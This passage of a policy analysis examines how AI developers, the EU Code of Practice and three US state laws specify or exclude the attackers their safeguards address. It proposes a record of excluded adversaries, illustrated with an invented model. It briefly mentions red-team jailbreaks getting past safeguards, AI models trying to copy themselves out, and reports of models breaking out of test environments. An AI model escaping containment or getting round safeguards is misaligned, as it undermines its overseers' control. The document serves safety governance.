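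Anthropic's risk reports are where such evidence would be expected. The company now publishes one every three to six months, and must include its criteria for choosing which threats to assess and an estimate of the risk that remains after its safeguards. It must do this for each threat model, whether or not an AI model has crossed a threshold. One report has separate chapters for known and novel weapons, and the chapter on known weapons includes about a page headed "Other threat variants".

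Outsiders also have a better chance to object than under version 2.2, when the yearly outside review covered only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures. Reviewers of a risk report now receive a nearly complete text, and Anthropic asks them to state publicly whether it contains enough information and which key claims they dispute. A reviewer could object that the report leaves out well-funded teams. But Anthropic must arrange such a review only if a report covers a model at the automated research threshold and omits important information from the public version, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy, requests one. For other reports, Anthropic is only working towards outside review.

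### Excluded states as customers

The exclusion of states in 2025 concerned theft, but a state can use a model through an ordinary account without stealing it. Anthropic says in its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) that over the previous six months it disrupted a series of cyber operations in which attackers used Claude. The attackers included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money and people with political motives.

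Neither version of the policy assigns these users to a threshold. In version 2.2, Anthropic listed cyber operations among the abilities it would keep assessing, and described the attacks but not the attackers. The four thresholds in version 3.4 do not include cyberattacks, although Anthropic deals with such misuse through its separate usage policy and its investigations. The omission may be deliberate, because the policy is meant only for the most catastrophic risks. Still, the policy does not specify which attackers the safeguards should stop in cyber operations, the field with the clearest evidence of capable attackers using Claude.

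### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also describe attackers mostly in connection with weapons. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at meaningful help for novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) in creating known threats. The "Critical" threshold covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole process without people. An expert who wants help with a known threat falls between the two, much as in Anthropic's table. The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm in Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework refers to actors with low to medium resources, which includes some attackers with more than a novice's means but not a well-resourced state.

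For cyberattacks, both companies defined their thresholds by what a model can do or how much harm could follow, without naming an attacker. This has the advantage of not excluding any attacker by definition. But a company still has to choose an attacker when it tests its safeguards, since a red team has to imitate someone. Anthropic's list of thieves was unusual because it publicly identified attackers group by group, which gave critics specific wording to dispute. Anthropic could also withdraw the list without outside approval, though this freedom matters less where the law requires a developer to name its threat actors.

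## The EU Code of Practice: a duty to name threat actors

In July 2025 the European Union published *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts wrote after consulting companies and other groups. Under its safety and security chapter, AI developers are asked to specify which attackers they defend against. This duty covers people who might steal a model's weights, but it does not clearly cover people who open an account and misuse the model.

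### What a signature means

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Companies that provide the most capable models, those posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Code is a voluntary way to show that a company meets these duties. Providers may use other methods instead, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Samwald and colleagues warn that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

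The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a provider with inadequate safeguards up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Each signatory writes its own risk management framework and may revise it, as Anthropic revises its Responsible Scaling Policy. But the signatory must explain in a changelog how and why it made each change, and must send the unredacted text within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

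### Thieves

Measure 6.1 commits each signatory to a "Security Goal" that "specifies the threat actors that their security mitigations are intended to protect against". The goal must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and the signatory must take into account what its models can do now and are likely to be able to do later. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a signatory may add threat actors but may not leave out any of these.

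Samwald and colleagues define the outsiders almost exactly as RAND defines its third category of attacker. These outsiders are roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major infrastructure for cyberattacks already in place but no access to the company. A gang with €5 million is stronger than this, so a provider has to include it only if it counts as an "expected" actor.

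The Code defines insiders much more widely than Anthropic's 2025 policy does. Its definition covers senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, AI models that try to copy themselves out, and accidental leaks. Two months before the Code appeared, Anthropic had excluded its own staff with access to the systems that process the weights. A security goal with that exclusion would be hard to reconcile with Measure 6.1. Because the Code's definition depends on access to sensitive resources rather than employment, it arguably also includes a cloud company's technicians.

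The minimum set of threat actors in Measure 6.1 does not include states. Read literally, the measure requires a provider to include a foreign intelligence service in its security goal if it expects that service to target it. But the provider decides which attackers to expect, and Measure 6.1 does not require it to list those it considered and left out. If a security goal names only the two compulsory groups, a reader cannot tell why states are missing.

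Providers also do not have to state in the goal how reliably the defences would work. An appendix partly makes up for this by listing measures, such as background checks on people who could obtain access to the weights, limits on who may enter data centres, and trusted execution environments "as appropriate". A provider that departs from a listed measure must use another that achieves the same objective. The appendix does not mention physical attacks on trusted execution environments, though the limits on entering data centres would make them harder.

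Some models are exempt from these security commitments. If anyone can already download a more capable model, a provider doesn't have to protect its weaker one, presumably because a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. The duty also ends when a provider publishes the weights itself.

### Misusers

The Code has no equivalent of Measure 6.1 for people who misuse a model. Signatories must develop "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk, in an appropriate number and level of detail, but these scenarios do not have to identify an attacker.

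| | People who steal the weights | People who misuse the model |
|---|---|---|
| Must the provider name them? | Yes, in the security goal | Not expressly |
| Weakest set of attackers it may choose | Ten professionals with up to €1 million, and insiders | No minimum |
| Required defence | Measures that meet the security goal | Safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking |
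| What the AI Office receives | The goal, and an account of how the measures meet it | Results of risk modelling, and the safeguards with their limitations |
| What the public receives, if publication is necessary | A high-level description of the security measures | A high-level description of the assessment results and the safeguards |

The appendix on testing does mention misusers. When a provider tests a model's abilities, it must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example by giving it tools or retraining it. If the scenario contains only an undergraduate working alone, the provider only has to match that undergraduate's skill at elicitation.

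The same appendix narrows this loophole by requiring state-of-the-art elicitation whoever the attacker is, so a provider cannot justify a weak test of the model by assuming a novice attacker. But elicitation is skill with AI, not with pathogens or computer networks. A provider could elicit everything the model knows and still measure only how much it helps beginners, as in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues.

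Other parts of the Code suggest that providers should consider stronger attackers. The four risks that every signatory must assess include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Samwald and colleagues define this risk to include both lowering the barriers for malicious actors and "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved", and the second would apply to a skilled team. They also list the "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" among possible sources of risk. A provider that considered only novices would therefore have a weak defence if the AI Office noticed the gap and objected that its scenarios were not appropriate.

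METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote an example framework that follows the Code. The framework's summary of technical mitigations requires security measures to protect against threat actors, but it does not describe the people that safety measures, such as filtering the training data, should stop. A company that used the example as a template would probably reproduce this difference.

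### What a provider could leave unsaid

Suppose a provider releases a model that can help with biology. Its risk scenario is that a graduate with no laboratory experience tries to use the model to make a known pathogen. The provider hires testers to attack the model's safeguards, finds that the graduate would get little help, and judges the risk acceptable without considering a dozen trained microbiologists with several million dollars.

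The provider must give the AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model. The report must include a detailed justification for accepting the risk, the results of the risk modelling, the provider's assumptions about how people will use the model, and the limitations of its safeguards. The Office would see the graduate in the risk modelling. But the provider would not have to state that it did not consider expert teams, so an official would have to infer this from their absence, as readers of NSA's Windows profile had to infer which attackers were excluded.

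Measure 7.2 comes closest to requiring a list of exclusions. The provider must describe the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification would no longer hold. If the justification holds only against novices, an attempt by an expert team is arguably such a condition. However, Measure 7.6 treats these conditions as events that may require an update to the report, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of changes after release, such as a new tool that makes the model more capable. A provider could reasonably read Measure 7.2 as covering only such changes and leave out attackers who already exist.

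A company can name its threat actors to the AI Office without making them public. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of the framework and the model report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary has to include high-level descriptions of results and safeguards, but it does not have to include the security goal or the scenarios.

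Outsiders have one good way to test a provider's assumptions about who might misuse its model. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable model on the market, including a version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator could recruit trained biologists and show that the model helps them. The provider can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. But it chooses the evaluators by its own criteria, and it can skip this access for a model it considers as safe as an earlier one. By contrast, researchers who studied the Swiss voting system didn't need permission and could work from a numbered list of trust assumptions.

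CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. This seems right where the chapter deals with people who might steal a model.

### Three American states

California's SB 53 was the first of three state laws on frontier AI. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, and practices for protecting unreleased weights from "internal or external parties". The developer must therefore mention insiders in some way, but it does not have to describe how strong an attacker its defences would stop or to list any attacker it excludes.

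New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the amended version as closer to California's law, so a duty to list excluded attackers is unlikely. The New York State Senate's bill, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also has a section on rulemaking authority, which might let officials ask for more detail later.

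The definition of catastrophic risk excludes some attackers before a developer writes anything. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), all three states count a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The definition therefore covers a criminal who lets an AI agent attack a hospital on its own, but not one who approves each step, although the second may do the same damage and is the more familiar kind of hacker. The part on weapons has no such limit and covers "expert-level assistance" to anyone, skilled or not.

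Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" and risks from information that people can find without an AI model. The second exclusion resembles the argument that an attacker gains no advantage from the system. The act contains no explanation for excluding lawful federal activity.

### What an Illinois auditor can dispute

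The Illinois governor signed the law in early July 2026, after votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has such a requirement.

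The auditor gets unredacted documents and must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as makers of payment terminals chose and paid their laboratories. The law forbids financial ties between developer and auditor, as well as payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has some reason to be lenient.

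The audit covers compliance with the section of the law that requires the framework. An auditor can report that the developer did not follow its own framework, or did not describe one of the ten subjects. If the framework promises safeguards against people without scientific training and the developer provides those safeguards, the auditor would have to find that the developer complied, even if she thought trained people were the greater danger. Her recommendations concern policies and processes for ensuring compliance, so the law does not ask her to mention the missing attackers, though nothing forbids it.

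The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive a redacted copy, but the AI Office in Brussels gets unredacted documents unless national security law prevents it. From 2029, the agency must report each year on frontier AI safety and may recommend changes to the law. An auditor or critic who objects to the scope could try to persuade the agency to add a list of excluded attackers.

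California and Illinois also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. For example, if a company wrote that its safeguards stop people from making biological weapons, but had tested them only against novices, a prosecutor could call the claim misleading. The company would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. In Illinois only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

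### Enforcement so far

On 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets, one about safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 reports that the Commission is reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security, but Mondaq's more detailed account suggests that this number belongs to the requests on training data. The Commission did not name any recipients at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

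The requests followed incidents in which AI models were the attackers. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that models had broken out of test environments, and that a spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. The Code covers AI attackers better than human misusers, because its definition of insider threats includes AI models.

By 11 October the Commission had announced no violation, according to Arab48, and the requests do not imply one. It is therefore too early to know how strictly the AI Office will interpret "appropriate" in the rule on scenarios or "expected" in the rule on security goals.

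Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Office can require documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. If the answer is insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. An official could ask a provider which misusers it had considered and dropped, and a misleading reply could lead to a fine. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* describes how, in May 2026, the Commission still depended on providers' goodwill for access to models. OpenAI had offered access to a new model for cybersecurity, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access. The Commission now says it is building its own secure test environments.

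### How much to disclose

Laws in California and Illinois reflect developers' case for confidentiality by letting them remove material from published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, so readers at least know that something is missing. The Code does not similarly require developers to mark removals in published summaries.

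Civil society groups have accepted some secrecy. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments to SB 53 removed risk assessments of models that developers use internally from the public disclosure requirements, and the state now receives confidential summaries instead. Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action still sponsored the bill. Labour groups, AI safety groups and Anthropic supported it, and opposition came from Silicon Valley.

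Secrecy makes more sense for the details of a jailbreak or the layout of a data centre than for the kinds of attacker a company considered. Knowing which kinds it considered would help an expert team of attackers little, but it would show a government planning its own defences which attackers it can't rely on the company to stop. Anthropic's 2025 list of out-of-scope thieves shows that a developer can publish such information.

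Officials' reactions to candour may give companies a better reason to stay quiet. When asked about industry warnings of extreme danger, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, suggested that they might be marketing and added that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That is a reasonable answer to a company that warns of catastrophe and sells the product anyway. But a provider that admitted it could not stop expert teams might expect the same answer, while a competitor that left them out of its scenarios would avoid the question. An honest provider would be at less of a disadvantage if the AI Office asked every provider about such teams.

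## What a contestable record of excluded adversaries would contain

If the AI Office asked every provider about expert teams, each would probably answer in its own way, and officials would struggle to compare the answers. A common record of excluded adversaries would make them easier to compare. The fields of the record proposed here come from the cases above and from published guidance, and no developer has used it.

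### What the published guidance covers

The closest guidance on misuse safeguards is the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which divides a developer's work into five steps. The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve. For example, a usage rule against cyberattacks can become a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out. The developer then describes its planned safeguards, documents the evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute wants third parties to gather or assess some of the evidence and to criticise the final justification, and it sees value in publishing a version, redacted if necessary. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a "lightweight template" for developers.

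In the first step, the institute calls it valuable to include the threat actors the developer is considering and any assumptions the developer makes. A developer can do this without mentioning the actors it left out. Clymer and colleagues correctly write that their safety case, which covers only novices, satisfies this step.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. To meet the minimum for its first criterion, a developer must state the type of actor, the route to harm and the abilities of concern. This is meant to help outsiders find gaps in the risks that the tests cover, but none of the 28 criteria requires the developer to name the actors it left out, so outsiders have to find the gaps themselves.

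In its July 2024 draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the American standards agency NIST tells developers to keep a list of threat profiles. Schuett, Williams and colleagues, commenting on the draft for GovAI, want developers of the most capable models to publish a version of their safety case and explain what would invalidate it. They also suggest telling the government how large the misuse risk is and what the government could do to reduce it.

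### Eight fields

| Field | What the developer enters | Case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary class | Expertise, money, access and intent, each separately | The network device profile leaves buyers to infer how skilled the attacker is |
| Coverage | Covered or excluded | In the misuse safety case, experts disappear through a definition |
| Reason for exclusion | No advantage from the system, developer unable to stop them, another party's responsibility, or not assessed | AMD's 2025 bulletins repeat an exclusion without its reason |
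| Evidence | Whatever supports that particular reason | The misuse safety case relies on expert judgement for many of its claims |
| Who is left with the threat | A named party, and whether it has accepted | The Atomic Energy Commission left enemy attack to the armed forces without a recorded agreement |
| Voiding event | Something observable that ends the exclusion | Anthropic's 2025 exclusion of states depended on tests of the model |
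| Place in the top claim | The words that the exclusion adds to the claim | NSA's warning about hostile attackers did not reach the Windows 2000 security target |
| Log | Date, change, reason and who decided | The network device community reworded an assumption without explaining why |

The developer has to describe each class in detail because the same label can mean different things. In a sample text by McCaslin and colleagues, novices are a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. In the misuse safety case, a novice is one person with less than $30,000. Two students with $12,000 between them are novices only under the first definition, and a lone beginner with $25,000 is a novice only under the second.

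The reason for excluding a class of attackers determines what evidence the developer needs. If the developer claims that the class gains no advantage from the model, it needs a trial in which people of that class work with and without the model. If it cannot stop the class, it needs tests showing this, an estimate of the residual risk, and the name of the executive who accepted that risk. If another party is responsible, it needs that party's written agreement. If nobody has assessed the class, the developer enters a date by which it will have evidence.

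The reason for excluding a class of attackers also determines whether the top claim has to change. Attackers who gain nothing from a model add no risk, so a developer can leave them out of its tests and still make a claim about all attackers. The other three reasons leave a risk in place, so the claim must name the excluded class. Entering "no advantage" therefore allows a broader claim than entering "not assessed", which is a good reason to check the evidence for "no advantage" most carefully.

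The event that voids an exclusion should be at least partly observable to people outside the company. It need not involve the model, because other parts of a route to harm may become easier, as the AI Security Institute notes.

### An invented model and five classes

Suppose a company offers a model called Alder, which finds and repairs flaws in software but could also help someone break into hospital networks. The company decides that Alder may add at most $20 million a year to the expected damage from such attacks. It offers ordinary accounts with safeguards, and it offers security firms business accounts with fewer restrictions. It sorts possible attackers into five classes.

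| Class | Expertise | Money | Access | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | No training in computer security | Up to $15,000 | One ordinary account | A grudge or a small ransom |
| Skilled group | Two to five trained security testers | Up to $300,000 | Several ordinary accounts | Political disruption |
| Organised crime | Six or more professionals | Up to $5 million | Hijacked business accounts | Large ransoms |
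| State programme | Hundreds of specialists | Over $5 million | Any account, or a stolen copy of Alder | Sabotage in a conflict |
| Insider | Any | Any | Ability to switch off the safeguards | A grudge, payment or coercion |

These classes leave gaps. A politically motivated team of ten fits none of them, much as a well-funded team with a known weapon falls between Anthropic's thresholds. The record therefore needs a default rule that treats anyone who fits no class as excluded and not assessed.

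At release, the company covers only the lone novice. Red-team tests suggest that novices with Alder would add $8 million a year. The company records the other four classes as follows.

| Excluded class | Reason | Evidence | Who is left with the threat | Voiding event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled group | No advantage | Judgement of four employees | Nobody, since the company sees no added threat | A trial in which Alder raises skilled people's success rate by 20 percentage points |
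| Organised crime | Another party's responsibility | Contracts that require security keys | Business customers, who accepted by signing | Three hijacked business accounts in three months |
| State programme | Company unable to stop it | Thirty hired experts got past the safeguards in a week; the chief executive accepted the remaining risk | National cyber agency, which the company has told but which has not replied | New safeguards that withstand the same team for three months |
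| Insider | Not assessed | None | The company's security staff, who have accepted | 1 September, when the assessment is due |

The top claim reads: "Alder adds no more than $20 million a year to the expected damage from attacks on hospitals, not counting attacks by organised crime, state programmes or our own staff." It omits skilled groups because the company believes they gain nothing.

An argument about misuse can easily overlook insiders. The UK AI Security Institute leaves safeguards against model theft out of its principles, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, leaves organisational security out of its report on measures to limit misuse and other severe harms. Dividing the work this way is reasonable, but a developer who relied on these documents alone might have nowhere to record the threat of an employee switching off the safeguards.

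### A challenge from start to finish

The company gives the full record to a reviewer at an outside testing organisation. Such organisations already exist for some risks. SecureBio, for example, has assessed several models for biological risks before release and publishes the principles it follows.

The reviewer compares the rows for skilled groups and organised crime. The company expects professional criminals to go to the trouble of hijacking accounts to use Alder, but says that trained security testers would gain nothing from it. The two classes differ more in money and numbers than in skill. She therefore enters a defeater, a recorded reason why the claim may be false: "Skilled people may gain more from Alder than novices do, because they can tell which of its suggestions will work."

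She asks what question the company asked its four employees. It had asked whether Alder knows anything that a trained tester does not, and they had said no. She replies that a tester who learns nothing new from Alder may still work much faster with it. She asks for a trial, and the company agrees.

The company recruits 24 professional testers and gives each of them five days to break into a copy of a hospital network. Half of them use a version of Alder without safeguards. Three of the 12 testers without Alder succeed, compared with 8 of the 12 with it. The success rate rises by 42 points, from 25 to 67 per cent, which is more than double the 20-point rise that voids the exclusion. If Alder made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in Alder's favour about 5 per cent of the time. The result is not conclusive, but it is much better evidence than the opinion of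 four employees. McCaslin and colleagues recommend setting such thresholds before a test. Because the company did so, it cannot now argue that a 42-point rise is acceptable.

The company expects six skilled groups to try each year and each success to cost $10 million. Without safeguards, Alder would add 6 × (8/12 − 3/12) × $10 million, or $25 million a year, in expected losses from these groups alone. That is more than the whole limit, and the company has no evidence that its safeguards would stop skilled people, because it tested the safeguards only against novices.

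The company could narrow the claim by adding skilled groups to its exceptions. This takes no engineering, but the company would have to replace "no advantage" with another reason for excluding them and tell hospitals that they face an added threat. It could instead extend the safeguards, which it tries first. It removes Alder's ability to write working attacks from ordinary accounts and keeps it only for security firms whose identity it has checked. Twelve new testers then try with ordinary accounts, and four succeed. The added damage from skilled groups falls to 6 × (4/12 − 3/12) × $10 million, or $5 million. With the $8 million from novices, the total is $13 million, within the limit.

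The reviewer accepts the new safeguard but not the total. With only 12 testers in each group, the true rise in the success rate could be anywhere from zero to more than 40 points, and the limit leaves room for only 20. If the measured rise stayed at 8 points, the company would need more than 100 testers in each group to rule out a rise of 20 with 95 per cent confidence. It cannot recruit that many quickly, so it keeps the new safeguard and also narrows the claim by adding skilled groups to the list of exceptions. It changes the reason to "not assessed", because it has not measured the remaining gain well enough, and changes the voiding event to the date of a larger trial. It lists hospitals as the party left with the threat and informs their national association, which has not yet accepted this.

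The log records the old wording, the date of each change, the reviewer's objection and the name of the executive who approved the new claim. A hospital that relied on the earlier claim when it bought its defences can see what changed and why.

If the company had refused to run the trial, the reviewer's doubt would have stayed in the record as unanswered. McCaslin and colleagues similarly want reports to describe notable disagreements about results. The executive who approves a release should have to answer each such doubt in writing. Otherwise it may be ignored, as the Nimrod's open hazards were.

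### Whether to publish the exclusions

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that reports on how people might misuse a model could draw attention to the possibility or give away useful details. It therefore recommends sharing fully specified threat models only with trusted contacts, and keeping those for the gravest threats mostly private.

Some details in the Alder record would help an attacker. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer who buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls below what a novice might conceivably spend. If that developer published its exact figure for a novice's budget, sellers would know roughly the most it would pay and could offer more expensive jailbreaks to other buyers. News that thirty experts got past the safeguards in a week would also encourage people who might otherwise not try.

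But stating a class of excluded attacker and the reason for excluding it reveals much less than a fully specified threat model would. An intelligence service learns little from reading that a company cannot stop state programmes, since it could probably find this out by trying. The Frontier Model Forum already puts study limitations and the expertise of test participants in its public tier. Attackers who read there that all the participants were beginners can infer that the tests did not cover experts, whereas a hospital manager may need to see this stated.

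The forum also reports that some experts want developers to be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. An entry of "no advantage" is a claim of this kind about one class of people. It is also the entry that keeps the top claim broad, so the public has the most reason to see the evidence for that entry.

The case for publishing the class, the coverage and the reason is therefore stronger than the case against. For the most dangerous weapons, a developer might justifiably withhold a reason, such as an admission that it cannot stop a certain kind of group, but it should say that it has withheld one.

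### Long records and easy exclusions

The Alder record has five rows because it covers one harm and one argument. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends assessing safeguards separately for each major way of deploying a model, because a model's safeguards may differ between platforms. This is sensible, but five classes, three kinds of access and four harms make 60 rows. A busy executive would probably skim them, as the Nimrod project team did with the manufacturer's reports.

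McCaslin and colleagues count only information in the model report itself, so that readers don't have to search other documents. They also replaced vague questions with specific ones, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answers to a test, and found that a few sentences are enough for many criteria. A developer could likewise merge rows with identical entries and print the top claim and the excluded classes on one page. This makes the record easier to read, though people may still not read it.

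Outside objections also take time to answer. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the British cyber security agency and the AI Security Institute support public programmes for reporting ways around safeguards, but warn that sorting the reports could be a significant burden. Objections to the scope may be harder to sort, since there is no jailbreak to reproduce. A developer could reasonably require a critic to name the class, the entry she disputes and the evidence that would settle it, as Alder's reviewer did.

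A more serious worry is that developers will exclude more attackers once the record has a place to list them. CDT (2025), an American digital rights organisation, raised a related concern about NIST's second draft. It accepted that one document cannot cover every risk, but stressed that leaving some out should not deter developers from working on them further. "Not assessed" is the most tempting entry, because it needs no evidence. The due date limits this only if missing it has a consequence, such as restricting the model until the assessment is complete.

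Comparing companies' exclusions would also discourage them from excluding adversaries too readily, because a company that excluded four classes of adversary while its competitors excluded two would have to explain the difference. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, and exclusions recorded in a common format would be easy to add to such a study.

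But a common format cannot set a minimum range of attackers that developers must cover. McCaslin and colleagues point out that their standard grades only the reporting, so a report on badly flawed tests can still meet it. A developer who excluded everyone except lone novices could fill in all eight fields perfectly. Customers who read such a narrow claim might go elsewhere, but many buyers of Windows 2000 probably never read its claim. Only someone with authority over developers can require them to cover a class of attacker, as the EU's Code does for people who steal model weights.

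### A state that does not reply

The national cyber agency in the Alder record has not replied and may never reply. An agency that formally accepted responsibility might appear to approve the release, or might have to find money it doesn't have. It is also unclear which government the company should ask if it sells Alder in 40 countries.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* suggests that governments lack a settled way to reply. Early access to an Anthropic model gave selected companies and government agencies time to strengthen their cyber defences. SecureBio calls this an "ad hoc success" that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. When Anthropic released another model, Fable, to the public two months later, officials worried that people could get around its safeguards and raised their concerns informally.

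An agency is more likely to accept responsibility for an excluded threat if the developer sends it an estimate of the risk and a list of possible measures. The agency can respond to these, but can do very little with a notice that only names it as the responsible party. In an example from Schuett and colleagues, a model could greatly increase the cyber abilities of non-state attackers, and early warning would let a government put more resources into cybersecurity before the release.

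If the agency still doesn't accept, the record should show this, and the developer should not be allowed to give "another party's responsibility" as the reason for excluding the threat. The threat remains in the residual risk, and a named executive has to decide whether to release the model anyway. This does not protect the hospitals, but it stops the developer from treating the agency's silence as acceptance.

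### Three versions of the record

Most of these objections weaken if different readers get different versions. The Frontier Model Forum divides information into what developers can publish, what they should share among trusted networks, and what should stay with the few parties who need it. Schuett and colleagues similarly want one version of the safety case for the public and more detailed ones for outside evaluators, regulators and companies that build on the model.

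The public version of the Alder record would contain the top claim, the five classes with rough figures, the reasons, the parties left to deal with each threat, those parties' replies, and the log. Reviewers and government agencies would also get the exact budgets, the trial results and the details of each voiding event. Only the company, and perhaps a security agency, would see how the thirty experts got past the safeguards.

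McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer show withheld details to an independent party, such as an AI security institute, and print that party's statement in its report. The Alder record would mark each withheld entry and name whoever has seen it. Schuett and colleagues would also have developers publish a summary of what they share, with whom, and what they withhold. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could share specific vulnerabilities more widely once they have fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months. The same rule would suit the evidence behind old exclusions.

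The developer usually decides what belongs in each tier and who counts as trusted, so it can easily classify an embarrassing trial result as sensitive. Each additional reader may also leak the detailed version. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (RUSI, 2026), a paper from a British defence think tank, addresses the security of outside evaluators' access to models but does not cover access by government regulators or law enforcement, the readers a developer would most need to reach about a state programme.

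The people left with an excluded threat may also be in a tier that doesn't receive the detailed information. The Frontier Model Forum lists government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators among those who might receive it. Hospitals are not on the list, although in the Alder example they are left with every excluded threat. A hospital could learn from the public version that skilled groups are excluded, and could object, but it would have to rely on others to check the evidence, like a resident near a nuclear plant whose list of attackers is partly secret.
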